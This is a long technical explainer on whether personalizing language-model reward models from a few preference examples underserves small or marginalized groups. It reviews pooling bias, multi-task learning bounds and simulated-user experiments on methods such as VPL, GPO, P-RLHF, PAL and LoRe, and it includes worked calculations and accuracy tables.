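# Does personalizing AI from few examples underserve small and marginalized groups?

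## How few-example personalization works, and what counts as being underserved

Few-example personalization methods fit a language model to one person or group using a few to a few hundred recorded preferences. That is too little to determine how the model should answer every question, so the methods learn most of what they need from other people and use the recorded preferences only to adjust the result. Researchers propose them mainly to correct a problem with ordinary training, which fits one model to everyone's pooled preferences and so tends to follow the majority. But because these methods rely on what they learn from other people, they may help least when a person or group is unlike the rest.

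### Preference pairs and the reward model

Developers usually shape a chat model's behaviour by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect many preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. They use these pairs to train a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score, so that preferred answers score higher. They then adjust the language model until it tends to produce high-scoring answers. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, using the model's own probabilities in place of the scores.

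Scores and choices connect through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 100 and 50 explain a choice exactly as well as scores of 50 and 0, as Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*.

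The formula has no term for the person who chooses, and a generic model uses a single r for the whole population. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that when people disagree, a sufficiently flexible reward model fits the proportion of annotators who chose each option. If 70% of annotators pick the longer of two summaries, the model gives the longer one a 0.7 probability of being chosen. That is off by 0.3 for someone who always wants the longer summary and by 0.7 for someone who always wants the shorter one. In general, the error for each side equals the other side's share of the data times the size of the disagreement, so it grows for the minority as the majority grows. The language model then adds to the problem because it is trained to produce whatever scores higher. In an example from Gârbacea (2026), *Large Language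 Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like caveats, and training on their pooled choices pushes the model towards directness for everybody.

### Why one model per person needs too much data

The obvious alternative is to train a separate reward model for each person, but each person provides too little information. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) describes the limit in terms of bits. N yes/no preferences amount to N bits, which can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user, or 1,024 for ten preferences. That is few for a reward model, which has to rank answers on any subject for tone, length, politics and much else, and real choices distinguish fewer still because they are noisy and partly redundant.

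*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simplified, linear version of its model in which each person has an ideal answer, represented as a point in a space of D dimensions. D is the length of the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text. Finding each person's point separately takes a number of comparisons that grows with D, even if everyone shares one notion of which answers are similar. If each person's point is instead a mixture of K prototypes common to the population, the number grows only with K. DistilBERT, one of the small text encoders used in the paper, has a D of 768, while the experiments on text summaries used a K of 2. These figures show how the number of comparisons grows, not how many are needed. The guarantee also assumes that the number of people in training is at least on the order of D squared, which is about 590,000 for DistilBERT. PRISM, which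 Li and colleagues took to be the largest public dataset of its kind, has 1,500 people. The methods work in practice with far fewer people than the theory assumes, but reducing the number of comparisons each person must make still depends on having data from many others.

An early experiment showed the same difficulty. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, trained a separate reward model for each of several demographic groups on 15 or 20 examples of the group's survey answers. These models did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, and the researchers suspected overfitting, meaning that the models had memorized the examples without learning the opinions behind them. Training a separate model for each of about a thousand individuals proved impractical, so they tried it on only one of fifteen survey topics. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey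 on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, report that feedback is usually sparse in this field and that methods usually compensate by sharing information between similar users.

### What comes from everyone and what from the individual

All the main designs split the model into a large part trained on everyone's data and a small part specific to one person or group. They differ in what the small part is.

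The simplest design represents each user as a handful of weights. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model that gives each answer several basis scores instead of one. It fits the basis scores and every user's weights together, using preference pairs from many users; the weights are never negative and add up to 1. For a new user, it freezes the basis and fits only that person's weights. Suppose there are two basis scores, one that happens to track brevity and one that tracks detail. A short answer scores 2 and 0 on them, and a long answer scores 0 and 1. For a person with weights 0.8 and 0.2, the short answer totals 1.6 and the long one 0.2, so the model predicts that this person will pick the short one with probability 0.80. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, that probability falls to 0.40. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and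 colleagues, 2025) uses a similar combination of base rewards and infers a user's weights from ten responses. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to the default answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 67% of the time.

Scoring answers with a weighted average of shared basis scores limits which preferences the model can learn. If a person prefers an answer that every basis score ranks lower, any weighted average of those scores ranks it lower too, so no number of examples from this person will put the pair in the right order. Chen and colleagues, whose prototypes work on the same principle, acknowledge that their model will not generalize to a newcomer who falls outside the range that mixtures of the prototypes can reach. One part of their error bound for newcomers shrinks as the newcomer supplies more comparisons, but the other shrinks only as more people enter the training data. Who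 those people are also matters. Bose and colleagues divide each user's loss by the number of pairs that the user supplied, so a prolific annotator shapes the basis no more than an occasional one, but ten people with an unusual taste among ten thousand still shape it very little.

Li and colleagues' method, P-RLHF, builds personalization into the language model itself. Each user in the training data gets an embedding. In their experiments, this is a block of ten learned vectors placed before the prompt like ten extra words. The embedding is the sum of a shared embedding and a personal offset or, in another version, a mixture of a few cluster embeddings, similar to the prototypes above. Training adjusts the language model and the embeddings together. Part of the loss uses each person's own embedding and part uses the shared one, so the shared one captures what people have in common. A new user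 gets the shared embedding. The model can also use a written self-description if the user has supplied one; otherwise, the user effectively gets the generic model until somebody retrains the system.

Variational preference learning (VPL), developed by Poddar and colleagues, removes the need to retrain. A second network, the encoder, turns a few of a user's labelled pairs into a latent variable z, a short list of numbers that represents what is particular about that user. The reward model then uses z when it scores each answer. Both networks are trained on data from all users, so an individual only has to supply the pairs that go into the encoder. Poddar and colleagues have in mind a survey of two to eight questions. The training objective rewards correct predictions and penalizes values of z that stray from a common starting distribution, which discourages the encoder from inferring too much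 from a few answers.

That penalty can outweigh the benefit of using z. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL sometimes ends up ignoring z altogether, so it treats all users alike even though it computes a z for each. With four simulated types of user, it predicted 57.0% of choices, against 57.1% for the generic model. They traced this partly to noisy, hard-to-compress feedback and partly to a reward model that can do well enough from the prompt and answer alone. In one check, on a simpler dataset, they reversed every choice a user had made to create an imaginary user with opposite tastes. In the failed runs, the encoder produced practically the same z for both. Training the encoder to give such mirror-image users mirror-image values raised accuracy with the four types to 61.6%. The failure is not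 universal, since Poddar and colleagues had reported a clear gain with four types, 61.5% against 53.5%, using a smaller and older language model.

Group Preference Optimization (GPO), from Zhao and colleagues, goes a step further and learns the act of adapting. Its data are survey answers from demographic groups and countries, where a group's preference for an answer is the share of its members who chose it. Training repeats one exercise many times:

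1. Pick a training group at random.
2. Divide its answers at random into a context set and a target set, varying the size of the context.
3. Have a small transformer, separate from the language model, predict the target answers from the context.
4. Correct the transformer's weights according to the error.

After enough training rounds, the transformer learns a general rule for predicting the rest of a group's answers from a few of them. A new group supplies only a context set, and the model's weights don't change. This is called meta-learning. All groups share the same inference procedure, and how well it works for a new group depends on whether the training groups varied in the ways that matter for that group.

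The simplest way to use a person's examples is to put them in the language model's prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that, with a model not trained to use such examples, adding a group's answers to the prompt made predictions worse than adding nothing, perhaps because the format was unlike anything in the model's training text. Singh and colleagues therefore trained a model to use such examples, on more than a million synthetic preferences from invented users. At each training step, the prompt contains a few of one user's choices, and the model has to predict another of that user's choices. In a variant, the model first writes a description of the user and then uses it to answer.

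How much a model can learn about a user from examples in its prompt is disputed. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, proved that for some users, a transformer that adapts this way stays biased even with unlimited yes/no examples, and showed that adding the time a person takes to choose can remove the bias. They conclude that binary preferences are not enough, but their proof covers only a single-layer transformer limited to applying one fixed linear map to a summary of the examples. Under the same Bradley–Terry assumptions, ordinary logistic regression would recover the same users' preferences from enough yes/no choices on sufficiently varied pairs. So the bias comes from the architecture, and a deeper network might not have it.

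### Few examples, rare preferences and marginalized groups

Writers on personalization tend not to separate three conditions that can each occur alone: having few examples in the data, having preferences that few others share, and being at a social disadvantage. Li and colleagues prove a result about vote shares and infer from it that training may silence "minority communities". Kim and Kim go from a bias towards majority preferences to harm to underrepresented populations within two sentences. Gârbacea moves from the 60/40 split to the fact that annotators are mostly Western, English-speaking and educated. The confusion is understandable, because a skewed pool of annotators gives many disadvantaged groups few examples and makes some of their preferences rare in the pool.

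A dataset of several thousand people might include twelve airline pilots, with five recorded choices each. Pilots are well paid and well regarded, so this group is small but not marginalized. If these twelve like the same answers as everyone else, the shared part of any of the designs above fits them before they make any choices.

Li and colleagues tested a rare preference without the other two conditions. They took the ten most prolific annotators from a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts and relabelled their choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. Three in ten is not very rare, but the three had abundant data, and people don't face discrimination for preferring short summaries. P-RLHF fitted their preference so closely that it gave them empty answers. Li and colleagues count these as correct because an empty text is the shortest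 possible. The experiment is a fair test of whether a method can learn a minority preference, but it also shows that a method can fit recorded choices perfectly without helping anyone.

The remaining case is a disadvantaged group with plentiful data and ordinary preferences. Women in a country that pays them less than men for the same work could be such a group if they supply half of the preference pairs in a dataset and choose as men do. Personalization adds nothing here because there is no difference for it to learn. The model may still serve these women badly, for instance if both answers in a pair rest on the same stereotype. A preference pair records only which answer was preferred, so it doesn't capture a fault that both answers share.

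Demographic labels make it even harder to tell who is underserved, because members of a group seldom all agree. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues modeled individuals as well as groups. A model can closely match a marginalized group's average opinion and still mispredict the views of members who differ from that average.

### Three senses of "underserved"

A group may be underserved if the personalized model predicts its preferences poorly in absolute terms, less accurately than it predicts the majority's, or less accurately than the generic model did. The same results can show that a group is underserved under one of these definitions but not under another.

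In the absolute sense, a group is underserved when the reward model predicts its preferences poorly. The model gets a held-out pair right when it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Guessing gets 50%, so a group at 55% is clearly getting little. But the maximum possible accuracy depends on how consistently a group chooses. If its members choose A over B only 73% of the time, even a perfect reward model can predict only 73% of their choices. For a majority with firmer views, the maximum might be 95%. Low accuracy, or a gap in accuracy between groups, may therefore come partly from indecision rather than a bad fit. A high average can also hide a bad fit. Poddar and colleagues built a small dataset in which two kinds of user agree about the best and worst pets but disagree about those in between. The generic model was right on 95% of all pairs but only 63% of the contested ones.

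Measuring the gap to the majority answers a question about equality, and it has the known weakness of such measures: the gap also closes if the majority's service gets worse. The comparison with the generic model answers a question about harm. A group that loses by it would have been better off had nobody personalized anything, whatever happened to others. (Turned round, and stated in errors, this comparison is the benefit of personalization.)

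A group can gain from personalization while its gap to the majority widens. For example, if the generic model is right on 70% of the majority's pairs and 55% of a small group's, and personalization raises these figures to 88% and 63%, the small group gains 8 points but its gap grows from 15 points to 25.

A similar effect appears in measured results. Chen and colleagues compared users whose data were in the training set with newcomers, using the summaries dataset with its simulated preferences for long or short summaries. Their own models, the two PAL rows in the table below, had ten examples from each newcomer. P-DPO, the training method of P-RLHF, had none because it gives newcomers the shared embedding. The gaps and gains in the table are calculated from the accuracies they reported.

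| Model | Users in training data | Newcomers | Gap | Newcomers' gain over generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic (DPO) | 58.9% | 55.4% | 3.5 points | – |
| PAL-B-Tiny | 79.5% | 74.7% | 4.8 points | 19.4 points |
| PAL-B-Large | 92.8% | 91.6% | 1.2 points | 36.3 points |
| P-DPO, individual embeddings | 91.0% | 55.3% | 35.7 points | 0.0 points |

With PAL-B-Tiny, the newcomers gain 19 points but fall slightly further behind. The gap widens by 1.3 points, which is not much more than the variation between training runs. The PAL models also differ from the generic one in more than personalization, since they use a different and much smaller language model. PAL-B-Large shows that the gap does not have to widen. However, the test is easy because the data contain exactly two tastes and the model has two prototypes, so the prototypes can describe every newcomer.

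The definitions of being underserved lead to different conclusions in the P-DPO row. The gap between newcomers and other people grows tenfold, and nearly all of that growth comes from other people's improvement. Newcomers score 55.3% with P-DPO, compared with 55.4% with the generic model. They are now badly underserved if we judge by the gap, but they have lost almost nothing relative to the generic model, and their results were poor in absolute terms with both.

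## What statistical theory predicts for groups with few examples

A reward model can mispredict a small group's choices because it has too few of them to learn from (sampling error) or because it fits one set of scores to people who disagree (pooling bias). More data of the same kind reduces sampling error but not pooling bias. Sampling error pulls accuracy towards the 50% expected from guessing, while pooling bias can push it well below 50%.

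### Sampling error and pooling bias

Suppose that 95% of people choose answer A over answer B with probability 0.8, and the other 5% choose B with probability 0.8. The pooled rate for A is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77, so a generic model scores A higher. That ordering matches 80% of the majority's choices and 20% of the minority's. Ten times as much data from the same population would make the estimate of 0.77 more precise but leave the ordering the same. Removing the minority's examples would also leave it the same, since the rate would only rise to 0.80. Those examples would reverse the ordering only if they made up more than half of the data, and it would then match only 20% of the other group's choices.

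This happens only on pairs where the majority and minority disagree. If those are a tenth of all pairs and the two groups choose alike on the rest, overall accuracy for the minority is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, compared with a possible 80%.

A better reward model does not remove pooling bias. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) compares a single reward model with an ideal predictor that gives every pooled rate exactly, and proves that the model's extra loss splits into two parts. Embedding loss arises when the model's features do not distinguish two different answers. Agreement cost arises when no single set of scores can reproduce the pooled rates, for example when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Richer features reduce the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost, because they expose more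 of these cycles. On three datasets of real preferences, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. But the ideal predictor is also pooled. In the 95/5 example, the generic model reproduces the pooled rate of 0.77 exactly, so its extra loss is zero, but its accuracy for the minority is still 20%.

Suppose that a model learns this one pair from the minority's choices alone and ranks first whichever answer the minority chose more often. With no examples, it guesses and has an expected accuracy of 50%. Expected accuracy rises to 68% with one recorded choice and 77% with five, close to the maximum of 80%. The standard error of the estimated rate at which the minority chooses an answer is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n) for n choices, or 0.18 for five and 0.09 for twenty. Halving it takes four times as many examples.

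On this pair, five examples from the group are more useful than any number from the whole population. But a reward model has to rank answers to questions the group has never seen, and five examples help little with those.

### What shared features buy

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe learning a simple reward model as logistic regression. The language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of d numbers, and the reward model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The regression fits these weights to preference pairs, using the differences between the two answers' lists. For LLaMA 7B, a mid-sized open model, d is 4,096.

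If a group has to learn all d weights from its own n examples, its squared error is roughly d/n, or 200 when d = 4,000 and n = 20. On the scale used in these theorems, setting every weight to zero, which ignores the group, gives an error of about 1. Any value above that means only that the group has too few examples to learn from, so the 200 should not be taken literally.

Now suppose that everyone's preferences depend on the same K features, each a fixed combination of the d numbers, and that groups differ only in how much weight they put on each feature. If there are N examples in all and n from the group, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

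squared error ≈ dK/N + K/n

The first part, the feature error, comes from estimating the K features, which consist of about dK unknown numbers. All N examples help estimate them. The second part, the weight error, comes from estimating the group's K weights using only its n examples. With K = 5 and N = 200,000, the feature error is 0.1 and the weight error is 0.25, for a total of 0.35, compared with 200 when using the group's examples alone.

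This is a very large gain, but other people's data can provide only so much of it. If N rises to two million, the total falls to 0.26, and no further data from other people can take it below 0.25. Sixty more examples from the group itself, for a total of 80, would bring it down to 0.16 with N unchanged. Sampling error still falls as 1/√n in the group's own examples, only from a much lower starting point. (Any noise added for privacy comes on top.)

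### The theorems and their assumptions

The formula comes from work on multi-task learning, where each task is a prediction problem with its own data and here corresponds to a person or group. *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) proves a bound of this form for linear regression. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan, 2020) proves one with dK²/N in place of dK/N, which raises the feature error in the example from 0.1 to 0.5. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (2020) extends the approach to nonlinear features. When the features are accurate, the number of examples a new task needs depends only on the complexity of the part specific to that task.

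Both linear theorems assume that all tasks share exactly the same K features and that every feature has weight in at least one training task. They also concern predictions of a continuous number, whereas a preference pair records a choice, but this difference seems to matter little. Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026) found in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning* that the shared features are about as hard to learn from yes/no outcomes, including those that follow the logistic function, as from continuous ones. Their proof for yes/no outcomes assumes normally distributed inputs, and a language model's internal numbers may not be normally distributed.

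The requirements on the amount of data are harder to meet. Du and colleagues require more examples from each training task than input dimensions. With d = 4,000, a dataset of 200,000 examples can contain at most 50 such tasks. A large demographic group might supply 4,000 preference pairs, but hardly any individual will. The method of Tripuraneni and colleagues can work with a few examples per task, but then it needs on the order of dK tasks, which is 20,000 here.

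Du and colleagues' bound is also an average over new tasks whose weights do not favour any feature. For one particular task, they guarantee only a bound up to K times larger. This larger bound is the relevant one for a small group, because the average over groups can be good even when the result for one group is bad.

Chen and colleagues prove the result closest to preference data, for a linear version of PAL. For a newcomer who makes m comparisons, the expected loss exceeds the best achievable with the shared parts by at most about

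√((D² + DK²)/P) + √(K/m)

where P is the number of people in the training data. (Their paper writes N for this.) With a D of 768, a K of 2 and the 1,500 people of PRISM, the first part comes to about 20, while the loss in their theorem cannot exceed 1. So at this size the guarantee is empty, which does not mean that the method fails.

Du and colleagues explain why the number of people can matter more than the number of examples. If the training tasks (here, people) are random draws from some population, then in some cases the error in the learned features falls only as the number of tasks grows, however much data each one supplies. To ensure that every example helps reduce this error, they had to assume that the tasks cover all the features. A hundred more pairs from the same annotators may therefore not make up for the people missing from a preference dataset.

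### Small groups with ordinary preferences

These theorems compare learning with shared features to a group learning alone. Whether personalization harms a group depends instead on how it compares with the generic model, and the same arithmetic is less favorable to personalization in that comparison.

Suppose the features are already accurate and the generic model uses the population's average weights. Its squared error for a group is then the squared distance between the group's weights and the average. Fitting the group's own weights replaces that error with K/n, so it helps only if the squared distance exceeds K/n, which is 0.25 when K = 5 and n = 20. The twelve airline pilots have average tastes and 60 recorded choices between them. The generic model has no error for them, while a model that fits their weights from scratch has an error of 5/60, or about 0.08. For a group at a squared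 distance of 1 from the average, fitting weights to 60 choices would reduce the error from 1 to about 0.08.

The formula predicts that plain few-example fitting slightly harms small groups with ordinary preferences but helps those with rare preferences, as long as the shared features can express them. Bayesian borrowing, which pulls a group's estimate towards the average when the group has few examples, reduces the harm.

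The harm shows up in data from real people. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 140 users of Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries. They then froze the shared part of the model and fitted personal weights for 60 new users. With five pairs per user, the personal weights lowered accuracy by 1.2 points compared with using the shared weights for everyone. With more pairs, the personal weights no longer lowered accuracy, but they didn't improve it either.

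### When a preference lies outside the shared features

The two-part formula assumes that K features describe everyone's preferences. But a group may care about something that none of them captures, such as whether an answer respects a religious rule that few annotators know. Examples from the group then help fit only the part of its preference that the features can express. No weighting of the features can recover the rest, so its squared size remains as a residual error.

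In *Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination* (2025), the error is at most on the order of the size of the part of a group's preference outside the learned features, plus noise of order √(K/n). The table below shows what this implies for a group whose preference has a squared size of 1, of which 0.36 lies outside those features. It again assumes K = 5 and d = 4,000, and ignores the feature error.

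| Group's own examples | Preference fully inside the features | 0.36 of it outside | Group learned alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 200 |
| 80 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 50 |
| 320 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 12.5 |
| 20,000 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.2 |

At 20 examples, the group with the unusual preference has the larger error, but both groups' errors are large enough that an observer might blame the small sample for both. By 320 examples, the other group's error has nearly gone, while the error for the group with the unusual preference has almost stopped falling. If the answers in a pair are equally likely to differ in any direction, a residual of 0.36 means that the model eventually orders about 80% of pairs as the group's true scores would. If the preference lies entirely outside what the model can represent, the model orders only 50% of pairs correctly, however many examples the group supplies.

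Learning from a group's own data alone does better than using the shared features only beyond about 11,000 examples. Tripuraneni and colleagues note that poor features can produce worse results than learning from a task's own data alone, an effect known as negative transfer. A group with 20 examples does not face this risk, because its own data are useless without help. *Learning from Similar Linear Representations* (Tian, Gu and Feng, 2023) covers tasks whose features are similar but not identical, and its methods are guaranteed to do at least as well as learning each task alone. That guarantee is of little use to a group with 20 examples, because learning alone does so poorly at that size.

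Whether the features can represent a group's preferences also depends on which weights a method allows. The theorems of Du and Tripuraneni and their colleagues allow negative weights, so a group that dislikes what others like needs no feature of its own. LoRe and PAL don't allow negative weights. Eldagla and colleagues compared the two approaches on invented users with often opposite tastes. With a single feature, LoRe predicted 50.9% of pairs correctly, while a version that allowed both positive and negative weights predicted 89.0% correctly. LoRe reached 88.8% with a second feature, which could represent the reverse of the first.

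### Why rare features are hard to learn

Increasing K can reduce the residual, but each added feature also gives every group another weight to estimate. In the running example with 20 examples and a residual of 0.36, the total error at K = 5 is 0.1 (features) + 0.25 (weights) + 0.36 (residual) = 0.71. If five more features captured everything that was missing, the residual would vanish, but the feature error would double to 0.2 and the weight error to 0.5, so the total would barely change, at 0.70. With 80 examples, the same change would reduce the total from 0.52 to 0.33. A richer set of features therefore helps a group with a rare preference mainly if the group also has a fair number of examples.

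The new features must also be the right ones, which depends on who is in the data. Tripuraneni and colleagues consider the extreme case in which no training task puts weight on a particular feature. The data then contain no information about that feature, so no method can recover it.

Cai and colleagues analyze the case where a feature is present but rare. In their example, all tasks but one depend on one feature, the remaining task depends on another, and each task has n examples. As long as there are no more tasks than examples per task, the squared error in estimating the shared features is about d/n. The lone task could do as well with only its own examples, so the other tasks' data don't help in learning the feature that only it uses. More generally, if a feature matters to only some tasks, its squared error is roughly d divided by the number of examples from those tasks. If a tenth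 of the 200,000 examples come from people who care about the feature, the error is 4,000/20,000 = 0.2. If only a hundredth do, the error is 2, which is too large for the model to learn the feature at all.

When the number of examples per person times the share of people who use the feature falls below about 1, a different term in Cai and colleagues' formula dominates, and adding people who do not use the feature increases the error. With 20 examples per person, this happens when fewer than about 5% of people use the feature. Each person's few choices give a noisy estimate that points partly in random directions, and adding more of these estimates makes it harder to find a direction that only a few people share. Cai and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the rate in their formula for every population with an equally weak feature, though a method that knew in advance which people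 to group together might do better in a particular case. They assume that everyone supplies the same number of examples, so their analysis does not cover a group that has both a rare preference and less data per person.

Diversity among users is therefore both a reason to want personalization and a condition for doing it well. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, proves the second point for a system that keeps learning from a fixed set of users. Together, the users' weights must cover every direction that could change which answer is best for somebody. If they do, a simple learner's total loss from suboptimal answers stays bounded however long it runs; otherwise, the loss grows at least logarithmically for any learner in a broad class. A single user who cares about a feature is enough to meet Kang's condition, but Cai and colleagues' rates show how much data it takes to learn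 a feature that so few users care about. Kang's simulation ran for 400,000 rounds with ten users, or about 40,000 choices each, far more than in few-example personalization.

Developers can also change the training objective so that the worst-served group counts for more, as *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) does.

### What has to be measured

None of these theorems gives the value of K for human preferences or the size of the residual for any real group. If most people's preferences combine a few common features, small groups need perhaps a few dozen examples and lose little accuracy. If many groups care about things that the rest of the population ignores, their error will stop falling after a few examples and stay high.

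Eldagla and colleagues offer some evidence on how much individuals differ. Their method splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part. On Community Alignment, removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. On both that dataset and PRISM, a user's own weights predicted that user's choices no better than a randomly chosen other user's weights did. For invented users whose tastes did differ, a user's own weights did better by about 40 points. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so PRISM has enough data to reveal a strong personal preference of that kind.

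One explanation is that these people mostly want the same things. Another is that they differ in ways the underlying reward model's features do not express, which is what a large residual would look like. The experiment's results are consistent with both explanations and, as the researchers acknowledge, with weaker preferences.

Because the results are averages, they also reveal little about small groups. The Community Alignment sample had 200 users. If personal weights had raised accuracy by ten points for four of them and done nothing for the rest, the average would have risen by 0.2 points, about the same as the variation between runs. The sample also excluded anyone with fewer than 50 usable pairs. To measure the residual for a particular group, researchers would need to fit its weights on increasing numbers of its own examples and check whether accuracy levels off below the maximum that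 the group's consistency allows.

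## Experiments with simulated users whose preferences are rare

Simulated users let researchers test directly how a method treats people with rare preferences. The researchers set what each user prefers, how many others share that preference and how many preference pairs each user supplies. They can then check how much of each user's preference a model has learned. Real people's true preferences are unknown, and few datasets contain enough people with an unusual one.

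Two studies with simulated users seem to contradict each other, though they use the same benchmark. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) concluded that personalization protects minority viewpoints. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found that two well-known personalization methods served users with rare preferences worse than a generic model did.

### How the benchmarks create rare preferences

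Both studies use the Personal-LLM benchmark, which *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) introduced. It contains 10,402 prompts, each with eight answers from language models that were strong at the time, and scores for every answer from ten existing reward models. A simulated user is a set of ten weights, one per reward model, and prefers the answer with the higher weighted total. The weights are drawn at random, and a parameter, α, controls how even they are. When α is large, every user's weights are nearly equal, so users prefer much the same answers. When α is very small, each user has almost all the weight on one reward model, so the user's preferences nearly match that model's scores.

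A rare preference in this benchmark is therefore roughly that of a reward model that ranks answers differently from most of the other nine. All ten models do well on a standard test of telling good answers from bad ones, so they differ mainly in how they rank fairly good answers.

Zhao, Ni and colleagues also used DSP, a dataset with five answers to each prompt, one plain and four in different styles. They gave each of 500 simulated users one favourite type of answer. 60% of users preferred the academic style and 25% the business style. The minority consisted of users who preferred the literature style, the entertainment style or the plain answer, with 5% of users for each.

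### Eight users with plenty of data

Dong, Hu and colleagues used eight reward models directly as eight users. They worked out the majority's choice on each pair and how often each user agreed with it. The most conventional user agreed 93% of the time, while User 8, whom the researchers treat as the minority, agreed only 33% of the time.

They compared eight methods, most of which used LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from 2023. They tested the generic model, an existing reward model without further training, VPL, GPO and P-RLHF (which they call "Personalized RM"). They also tested a separate reward model for each user, a shared model that sees the user's ID in the prompt, and a language model that sees three of the user's most relevant past choices. The table below gives each method's accuracy for user 8, and its mean and lowest accuracy for the other seven users, calculated from the accuracies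 they report.

| Method | User 8 | Mean of the other seven | Lowest of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 40% | 65% | 60% |
| Generic model | 35% | 77% | 58% |
| User ID in the prompt | 36% | 79% | 69% |
| Past choices in the prompt | 60% | 47% | 33% |
| VPL | 35% | 77% | 58% |
| GPO | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| P-RLHF | 57% | 88% | 83% |
| Separate model per user | 71% | 82% | 73% |

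The generic model scores 35% for user 8, almost exactly the rate at which this user agrees with the majority, as pooling bias would lead us to expect. A separate model doubles that score. P-RLHF closes only part of this gap for user 8, but it does better than separate models on average because the other seven users have enough in common for each one's data to help with the others. It also does at least as well as the generic model for every user, whereas separate models score 2 and 5 points lower than the generic model for two of the conventional users.

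VPL's accuracy matches the generic model's to the nearest percentage point for all eight users. VPL would produce this result if it ignored the latent variable z, as Kim and Kim found it did in their own tests.

GPO has the best result for user 8, who has the rare preference, but falls below 50% for two other users. For one of them, user 2, GPO gets 46% and the generic model 82%. GPO reversed the usual pattern here, because it predicted the rare preference well but did poorly for a user whose preferences the generic model predicted well.

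These results come from far more data than few-example personalization allows. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 pairs, and the advantage of sharing data depended on their size. P-SOUPS, another of the three datasets, has six simulated users with directly opposed tastes in expertise, level of detail and style. With 1,000 training pairs, separate models reached 74% on it and P-RLHF only 55%. With 10,000 pairs, P-RLHF was ahead, 83% to 79%. When users want opposite things, a shared model seems to need a good deal of data before it can tell them apart, and until then it mixes them up. (The third dataset contains real people's choices between summaries. Its five annotators agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time, so it has no minority user in this sense.)

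In a separate test on Personal-LLM, the researchers gave each method 30, 100 or 300 pairs from new users. GPO averaged 83% with 30 pairs and 85% with 100, as good as separate models trained on each user's full data. The generic model got 74%. Copying the model of the most similar existing user did about as well as the generic model, and fine-tuning the generic model on the new user's pairs did slightly worse. This is the study's strongest evidence for few-example personalization, but the researchers report only averages over the new users, which don't show how well GPO served those with unusual preferences.

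Dong, Hu and colleagues also warn of a "personalization tax", a loss of safety and reasoning ability when a model adapts to individuals. Their starting reward model scored 92% on a safety test. Separate models for the P-SOUPS users scored 82%, while a generic model trained on the same data scored 70%. With Personal-LLM data, the separate models scored 88% and the generic model 83%. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from training on these preferences, and training separate models for individuals reduced it.

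### Fifteen users with twenty pairs each

The PAFO experiment on Personal-LLM has 100 simulated users and sets α to 0.001. Zollo and colleagues found that users clustered tightly around the ten reward models even when α was 0.01, so about ten of the 100 users probably share nearly the same preferences as each reward model. Every user has 20 training pairs and 20 test pairs, and each pair contains the user's favourite and least favourite of the eight answers.

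For each of a user's pairs, the researchers computed the share of other users who would rank the pair the same way. The average of these shares is the user's support rate. The 15 users with the lowest support rates are the minority and the other 85 are the majority.

| Method | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic model | 56.67% | 87.88% | 31.47% | 78.76% |
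| VPL | 50.33% | 86.71% | 30.91% | 77.18% |
| GPO | 34.00% | 88.82% | 33.73% | 78.22% |
| P-RLHF | 70.33% | 89.29% | 69.67% | 78.40% |

On Personal-LLM, GPO ordered 102 of the minority's 300 test pairs correctly (34%), while guessing would get about 150, give or take 9. The obvious explanation is pooling bias towards the majority's taste. The gap is too large to come from an unlucky selection of test pairs, and sampling error from a shortage of training examples would not by itself push accuracy below 50%.

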